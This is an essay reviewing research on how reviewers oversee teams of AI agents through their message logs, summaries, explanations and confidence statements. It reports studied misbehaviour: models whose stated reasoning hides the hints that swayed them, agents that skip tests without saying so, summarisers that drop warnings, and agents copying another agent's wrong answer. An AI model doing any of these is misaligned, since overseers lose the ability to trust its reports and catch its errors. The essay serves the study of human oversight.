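A company can show a reviewer all of the messages its agents send each other, a shortened version, or none. Seeing the messages might change how she feels about the agents and help her find faults. Researchers have mostly studied feelings by having robots communicate in front of people, and fault-finding by having people or models read the logs of language-model teams.

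### How people react to hidden communication

Robots can exchange data silently over a network, so a person beside them may not notice. In a 2015 study by Williams, Briggs and Scheutz, participants gave commands to robots in a simulated nuclear disaster, and the robots passed information to each other either aloud or silently. *From One to Another* (Tan, Reig and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants described the silent communication as creepy. It also cites an experiment by Fraune and Šabanović in which bystanders' attitudes did not differ significantly whether simple robots communicated loudly, silently or not at all. People may mind hidden communication more when they are working with the robots than when they are only watching.

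Tan and colleagues tested a handover between two robots. A humanoid receptionist asked each participant where they wanted to go and how fast they wanted to walk. It then summoned a wheeled guide robot that could only beep. There were three groups of 12 people:

- In the silent group, the receptionist didn't mention that it had passed on the request.
- In the announcement group, it said that it had sent the information to the guide.
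- In the recital group, it repeated the request to the guide aloud.

People liked the receptionist more when it recited the request than when it stayed silent (6.60 against 4.55, p = 0.025). They rated the guide's competence at 5.32 out of 7 in the silent group, 6.25 in the announcement group and 6.28 in the recital group. The announcement therefore raised the guide's competence rating about as much as the recital did, but it didn't let people check that the guide had the right destination. If people react to software the same way, a line such as "specification sent to coding agent" could make the refund team look more competent without showing the reviewer what the specification contains.

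Trust in the guide did not differ significantly between the groups. It averaged 6.0 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, and participants had already seen the guide complete a practice run. People in the silent group tended to be warier than those in the recital group (3.12 against 1.73), but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). Tan and colleagues analysed wariness separately because it correlated only weakly with the other five trust items, which fits the view that distrust is more than low trust.

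After the practice run, participants followed the robot guide only as far as the laboratory door. They never found out whether it had understood where to go, so the experiment measured their impressions of the robot, not whether those impressions were accurate.

*Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock, 2023) compared silence, unintelligible beeps and natural language between two robots. Beeps led to lower trust and stronger feelings of exclusion than either silence or natural language. The researchers think people are highly sensitive to signs of ostracism and took the beeps as one. Showing the reviewer a log full of undefined shorthand might therefore lower her trust more than showing her nothing. This is only a guess, because a text log is very different from two robots beeping in the same room.

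Only two experiments, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock, clearly measured trust while varying whether people could follow what machines told each other. Both used robots, and neither tested whether people trusted a reliable team more than an unreliable one. No comparable experiment seems to exist for teams of language-model agents.

*Observable Social Life Spaces* (2026), a related study, gave a conversational agent the persona of a restaurant chef and a simulated social life. Some of the 24 participants could watch the agent's daily activities and interactions, and the study tested whether this made people see the agent as more of an equal. Watching a chef's social life is different from reading the messages behind work that one has to approve.

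In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), some users of a tool for simulating human teams said they would trust it more if they could see what it was doing. The researchers did not vary what users could see, so they did not test whether transparency would increase trust.

### What a log can show

Some faults occur between agents, and the finished work may not show where they came from. If the refund page fails for payments in yen, the testing agent may have missed the problem, or the coding agent may have ignored its report. The reviewer has to read the agents' messages to each other to find out which happened.

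MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways in which agent teams fail. It groups them into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Three people who independently labelled 15 logs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

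Cemri and colleagues also had a language model label logs. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model reached 94 percent accuracy against expert labels and a kappa of 0.77. If the 94 percent is raw agreement, the formula for kappa implies that chance alone would produce about 74 percent agreement, probably because most logs don't contain most kinds of failure. The kappa is therefore the more informative figure.

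*Ask Your Advisor* applies the taxonomy to agents that can consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair software, many failures involved inadequate checking. When the agent did not choose for itself when to consult the stronger model, failures between agents also became common, especially ignored advice. Ignored advice and bad advice can produce the same broken code, but they need different remedies.

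*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Three other language models that saw only a team's final response and the correct answer sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. They could also miss problems that were evident during the run, such as a task that never ended properly. A good record of the run would preserve evidence of such problems.

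Even a complete log contains only what the system recorded, which is a particular problem when agents work for different organisations and keep some information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in such teams with those in MAST and finds some that MAST doesn't include. An act that serves one organisation can also be a failure for another. A bank's agent may be following the bank's instructions when it withholds its fraud rules from the refund team's planning agent, but the shop then loses a day looking for a fault in its own code. The reviewer can read every message between the two agents and still not learn why payments fail.

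### Which agent caused the failure, and at which step?

Finding where a failure began is harder than saying what kind of failure it was. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard this is for people and for language models. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams that tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. Each failure is labelled with the responsible agent and the step at which it made its mistake.

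Zhang and colleagues count a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected and later steps adjusted to match, the mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. For example, the planning agent might specify the wrong rounding rule at step 3, and the testing agent might skip the rounding test at step 12. Correcting either mistake would have kept the fault from customers, but only the planning agent's mistake is labeled as the cause. The label is useful for deciding what to repair first, but less useful to a reviewer deciding whether to rely on the testing agent, because it leaves out that agent's mistake.

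Three experts in AI agents labelled the failures. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or roughly 27 minutes of expert time per failure. Sometimes they had to open the websites an agent had visited to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they had to discuss some disagreements to resolve them.

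Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to language models, using three methods. A model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the mistake. At best, the models named the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and found the exact step 14.2 percent of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On logs from Magentic-One, a mature team of five agents designed by people, the best method found the exact step only 8.77 percent of the time.

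The methods have weaknesses that a better model would reduce but not remove. In a log of 128 steps, finding the mistake by repeated halving takes seven decisions. If each decision is right 90 percent of the time, the model finds the right step 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). A model that reads step by step stops at its first false alarm. With a 2 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, it has a 37 percent chance of reaching a mistake at step 50.

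The models in this study, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The labels may also be part of the problem. *DoVer*, a method for debugging agent teams, starts from the finding that several different changes can each repair the same failed run, in which case there may be no single agent or step to blame. A diagnosis made from reading a log alone is an untested hypothesis, so the method changes something in the run and checks whether the task then succeeds.

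Developers can do this by hand with debugging tools that let them edit an earlier message and restart the team from that point. If the reviewer suspects the rounding rule at step 3, she can correct it and check whether the refunds are then correct. She can't do this with a read-only log, however clearly the agents write. But a rerun may succeed by luck, because language models don't always produce the same output twice. She would need to repeat both the original and the corrected run several times before drawing a conclusion.

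These studies show that logs contain useful evidence and that extracting it takes skill and time. They don't show how much reading the messages helps, because they didn't compare people who could read them with people who saw only the result. The experts also knew that every run had failed. A reviewer has the harder task of deciding whether anything is wrong, and an earlier study of oversight found that people can easily miss errors in an agent's record of its work.

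### More text than a person can read

If the reviewer needed 27 minutes per log, as the experts did, reading the logs for 100 pieces of code would take about 46 hours. That could still be worthwhile in the refund example, where knowing about skipped tests saved 92 hours per 100 pieces. But it is more than a working week, and the agents may produce the next 100 pieces in an afternoon. Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that AI output has grown so much faster than experts' capacity to review it that checking every case is now impractical.

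Reading a sample of logs is enough to learn which problems are common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* sorted failures from 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. The researchers then tested how many logs they needed to see each at least once:

| Failed runs sampled | Broad and narrower categories found | Specific types found |
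|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 80.8% |
| 200 | All | 91.9% |
| 500 | All | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All | 99.2% |

The rarest types of failure included poor information sharing and misreading a tool's output, either of which could cause a wrong refund. The sample also contained only failures. If one run in five fails, a reviewer who doesn't know which ones must read about 250 logs to see 50 failures. Even after she learns that a type of failure exists, she won't know which new logs contain it.

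Sanchez and Yu recommend choosing cases for review by risk and grouping similar ones, so that an expert can judge a pattern instead of each case. The expert might read every log about payments but only a few about page layout. For the rest, she needs a shorter version, which will leave out some information.

| Format | What the reviewer gets | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | Every recorded message | The one important line, among thousands of others |
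| Summary | A short account of the whole job | Whatever the summariser left out or misunderstood |
| Alert | A warning when a detector finds a problem | Any problem the detector doesn't recognise |
| Message linked to evidence | A claim and the log entry that supports it | Facts about which nobody made a claim |

Developers can combine several ways of reviewing a log. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and then designed a tool that shows a visual overview of the log, uses a language model to detect errors, and lets people add their own judgement. Some other tools arrange a log in layers, so that a developer can start with the team's main activities and open the individual operations behind any that look suspicious. This hides less than a summary because the original messages are still there, but a developer will open a layer only if the description above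 it gives her a reason to.

Alerts take the least time to read, but a missing alert can mean that the work is sound, that the detector failed, or that nobody designed it to look for the problem that occurred. A detector that responds only to crashes would miss the runs that *MAESTRO* describes, which finish normally with a wrong result.

#### Trusting the summariser

If another agent summarises the log, the reviewer has to trust that agent too. It can misreport the log or leave out a line whose importance it doesn't recognise. The summary "All three agents approved the code" may be correct but leave out that two of them simply followed the third. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that agents that debated a question gave unanimous wrong answers more often than agents that reconsidered it alone.

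A warning that the summariser omits does as much harm as one the testing agent never sends. Suppose the reviewer in the refund example reads only summaries, and the summariser leaves out a quarter of the "tests skipped" messages, whether the code is flawed or sound. With three hours per check and 20 per accepted flaw, as before, 100 pieces cost her:

| | Complete warnings | A quarter missing |
|---|---|---|
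| Pieces checked | 16 | 12 |
| Flawed pieces accepted | 8 | 11 |
| Hours spent checking | 48 | 36 |
| Hours lost to flaws | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 208 | 256 |

She lost 48 hours because of the omissions, about half of the 92 hours that the warnings had saved. The summaries would have to save her about 29 minutes of reading per piece to make up for this, slightly more than the 27 minutes that Zhang and colleagues' experts needed for a whole log. In this case, she would do about as well reading the logs herself, if she had the time and never missed a warning.

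Links to the log make it easier to catch false statements in a summary. A reviewer who reads that the yen tests passed can open the test result. But people may not act on what they find. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a system that answered questions about research papers, with and without a display that linked its claims to evidence. The display lowered their trust in the language model (d = 0.44, p = 0.015) but did not significantly change their reliance on it (p = 0.313). The researchers suggest that time pressure may have kept some participants from editing the answers. *PaperTrail* tested a single AI system, so its result applies to how evidence is presented, not to whether people should see agents' exchanges.

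Links don't reveal omissions, because a warning left out of the summary has no link. The company therefore has to test the summariser on logs whose contents it already knows. A random sample of 50 logs is a weak test, since only about eight would contain "tests skipped". A summariser that drops a quarter of such warnings would still report all eight about 10 percent of the time (0.75⁸). If the company instead picks 20 logs that all contain the warning, the chance that this summariser reports every one falls to 0.3 percent.

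The test should also include logs of sound work. Otherwise, a summariser that reports skipped tests in every log would get a perfect score, and the reviewer would still have to check all 100 pieces. Sanchez and Yu recommend such negative controls, along with reviewers who don't know which cases are controls, because a plausible interpretation can persuade people even if it is wrong.

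## Can a readable message win trust it does not deserve?

Readable messages may do harm if a plausible account can persuade people even when it is wrong. For example, the reviewer might accept flawed code because the coding agent describes it well. The main objection to relying on agents' explanations is that fluent text makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs, so they trust the agent more without judging its work any better.

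### Do explanations improve judgement or only acceptance?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to help people make decisions, the AI alone did better than both people alone and people working with the AI. Any explanation that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even without any understanding on their part.

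Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law-school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People with AI help were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the confidence score without an explanation, and 88 percent when they saw both.

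Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

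#### Visible reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users a version of it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how this affects people who have information the AI lacks. They had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same education and experience ratings the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw a personality rating, which counted most towards the right answer. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

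| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became more sceptical once they knew more than the AI, but people who saw its reasoning became sceptical to a lesser extent and made poorer use of what they knew. Brief and extensive reasoning had much the same effect. When people had no extra information, agreeing more often slightly improved their accuracy, because the AI was the better judge. The refund team's reviewer is therefore most at risk where she knows more than the coding agent, for example about how the shop rounds refunds.

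*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could rarely check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination described earlier, calculated from the acceptance rates.

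| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| A case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, the full reasoning did as well as the two-sided explanation on d′, a measure of that ability. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. However, with 25 people per group, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. The 7-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with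 two-sided explanations is about one standard error, so the experiment can't establish which format is best.

None of these formats would save the reviewer much time compared with checking everything. Suppose 20 of every 100 pieces of code are flawed, each check takes three hours, and each flawed piece she accepts loses her 20 hours. If she accepted sound and flawed code at the rates in the table, she would lose 339 hours per 100 pieces with bare answers, 304 with full reasoning and 297 with two-sided explanations. Checking all 100 would take 300 hours.

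Asking people whether an explanation helped would mislead the company about how well they judged the answers. Participants accepted more answers when they found the full reasoning helpful (87 percent, against 36 percent when they found it unhelpful), but they judged fewer correctly (56 percent against 67 percent).

### Length, tone and missing steps

Length can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that participants couldn't see.

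To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This figure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities contained information about their errors that people couldn't get from the explanations.

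In another experiment, people were more confident after long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the answer and phrase alone, so the extra words did not help them recognise mistakes. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are old, but longer answers from a newer model could also make readers more confident.

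Readers also overlook what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral judgement and said whether it contained an error. Participants reported errors in 69 percent of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66 percent of those with invented details, but in only 39 percent of those that skipped an important step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations. Skipped steps were the most common error in six models' unaltered reasoning. The testing agent makes this kind of error when it doesn't mention the tests it skipped.

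Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39 percent, although their trust ratings stayed the same. That estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in either kind rather than worse at telling the two apart.

### Does the stated reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

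A reviewer who reads an explanation carefully can still go wrong if it leaves out what the answer depended on. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint:

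faithfulness rate = influenced answers that mention the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 30 answers and the model mentions it in 12 of them, the rate is 40 percent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across the models, the rate for hints about what the user wanted to hear was 53.9 percent. An earlier test with the same kinds of hint, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In that test, unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident, so unfaithful reasoning may win more trust than faithful reasoning.

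A model's final answer can disclose less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examined 10,506 answers that matched a wrong hint. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore see no mention of the hint about two thirds of the time. Some of these answers may not have depended on the hint, since a model can choose the same wrong option without it.

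The rates are uncertain because researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 answers. The rates also vary with where and how the model receives the hint, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026).

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents that models can also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. Asking the model to review its own reasoning is an imperfect check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed an error of this kind, but also in 40 answers where they had not.

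An incomplete account can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a model's reasoning may reveal a lot about its behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the process inside the model. This agrees with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. But visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

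### Why agreement among agents can mislead

The reviewer may feel safer if several agents reach the same conclusion. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of code is sound, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). The chance that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

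0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98.5%

If the other two agents merely copy the first, they add no evidence, and the unanimous answer is right only 80 percent of the time. The middle row shows what happens if both copy the first agent in half of the cases and work independently in the rest:

| The other two agents | All three agree | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Work independently | 52% of the time | 98.5% |
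| Copy half the time | 76% of the time | 86.3% |
| Always copy | 100% of the time | 80% |

The reviewer should treat independent approvals differently from copied ones, even though the messages can look identical. Suppose sound and flawed pieces are equally common, a check takes her one hour, and accepting a flawed piece loses her 20. If three independent agents all approve a piece, her expected loss from accepting it unchecked is about 0.3 hours, so she should accept it. If two of them copied the third, the expected loss is 4 hours, so she should check.

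Very frequent agreement between agents can be a warning sign. Independent agents that are each right 80 percent of the time should disagree in almost half of cases. If they almost never do, they are either much more accurate than the reviewer thinks or not independent. Agents can also share mistakes without copying each other, for instance by running on the same model or working from the same faulty specification.

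#### How often agents copy a wrong answer

Agents do give up correct answers for another agent's wrong one. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving agent a question, the evidence needed to answer it and, in some runs, another agent's answer. They tested five models on five sets of tasks, including database queries and questions that required facts from several documents.

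Without a message, the receiving agents could reliably answer 2,667 questions. With a message, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1 percent. The rate reached 32 percent in the worst of the 25 combinations of model and task. Because the 2,667 include questions on which the sender was right, the overall rate for wrong messages alone must be higher than 11.1 percent. The researchers examined 82 of the changes from right to wrong, and in 77 of them (94 percent) the receiving agent had adopted the same wrong answer as the sender.

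In the 60 reasoning records that Gong and colleagues' annotators studied, the receiving agents typically cited the relevant evidence but followed the wrong answer anyway. A reviewer reading a log of such an exchange could easily mistake the citation for proof of an independent check. Labelling the message "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the agents to prioritize the evidence.

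To address this, the company can record each agent's answer before that agent reads the other agents' answers. The agents can then share their work, but the reviewer should count only agreement among the first answers as evidence from separate sources. This is better than stopping the agents from talking, which would also remove correct messages. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on the tasks for which the researchers report this effect.

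Mirsky and colleagues warn that apparent agreement isn't enough to show that agents are collaborating in a trustworthy way. Gong and colleagues tested only AI receivers, so their results don't show how strongly several agreeing agents sway a person. An experiment could show all participants the same three matching verdicts but tell only half of them that two agents had copied the first. If people understood that copied agreement is weaker evidence, the participants who were told about the copying would check the verdict more often.

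### Which remedies improve judgement?

A general warning can lead people to reject more wrong answers simply because they reject more answers overall, including correct ones. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several remedies, tested on people who received advice from language models, reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

#### Saying how sure the agent is

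Some of the best evidence is for statements of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues varied whether an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. People who read these responses estimated the model's accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who read ordinary explanations.

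This improved discrimination, but it did not make people's own answers more accurate. Most participants knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the models in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the models were right on 39 percent of those questions. The refund reviewer is better placed because she can check the code when in doubt. The researchers also only simulated the matching, by selecting responses afterwards. No participant worked with an agent whose wording was consistently informative, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use such wording.

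Calibrated statements don't always help a reviewer choose what to check. If 80 percent of the coding agent's work is sound, the agent can say "I am 80 percent sure" about every piece and be perfectly calibrated. The confidence scores in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were more informative. The AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was less confident, but only 1 of the other 25.

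The researchers used this difference to design an adaptive explanation, which gave arguments for both possible answers when the AI was unsure and for only one when it was confident. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But they were not significantly more accurate than when they saw only the confidence score, so the adaptive explanation mainly changed how often people accepted the AI's answers.

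A good confidence estimate is harder to get for a piece of software than for a multiple-choice answer. Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues showing that models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words. Mirsky and colleagues suggest basing statements of confidence on evidence about the task and on demonstrated performance. For example, the testing agent could report how often similar pieces of software were flawed.

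#### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation helps most when the reader can test it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem correctly judged 80 percent of the answers shown without an explanation, compared with 47 percent for those who couldn't solve it. No explanation raised the second group above 59 percent. An agent might therefore help the reviewer more by making its work easy to check than by arguing for it.

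Specific details make checking easier. When Gong and colleagues told receiving agents where the mistake in a message was, accuracy rose more than when they gave a general warning. Pointing to the wrong place did not help. The researchers already knew where the mistakes were, which the refund team usually won't, and they tested only AI receivers. Still, "line 40 rounds down, but the specification requires rounding to the nearest cent" gives the reviewer something she can verify in a minute, which a page about careful rounding does not.

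A case against the answer can also show the reader what might be wrong with it. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. This is a promising sign that such explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but it needs a larger trial. They can't help if the agent hasn't detected the flaw, or if it invents equally plausible doubts about everything.

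#### Thinking before reading the advice

Some designs make people form their own opinion before they see the AI's, a method known as cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, as evidence that this may reduce overreliance but require more effort. People may also reject more good advice.

An AI's advice can still persuade people who have already made their own decision. Everyone in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment decided before seeing the advice, and visible reasoning still raised agreement with an AI that lacked the most important information. No group saw the advice before deciding, so the experiment couldn't measure how much deciding first helped. Gong and colleagues also let AI agents answer before reading another agent's message, but this did not protect them from wrong messages.

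If the reviewer needed ten minutes to form her own view of each piece, 100 pieces would take her almost 17 hours. She could do this only for payment code, or for decisions where she knows something the agents don't.

#### Links to outside evidence

Sources seem to protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on incorrect answers, so a company that edits them out to make its agents sound more polished may remove a useful warning.

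*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. Unless people open the links and can tell whether the evidence supports the claim, the links don't help them distinguish claims that deserve trust from those that don't.

The evidence must also be independent of the agent that makes the claim. A link from "all tests pass" to the test software's record is independent, but a link to another agent's summary may not be. If three agents approve a piece of code, the reviewer should see which tests each of them ran. If the second and third agents link only to the first agent's report, she is relying on one agent, and the chance of a mistake in the earlier example is 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent.
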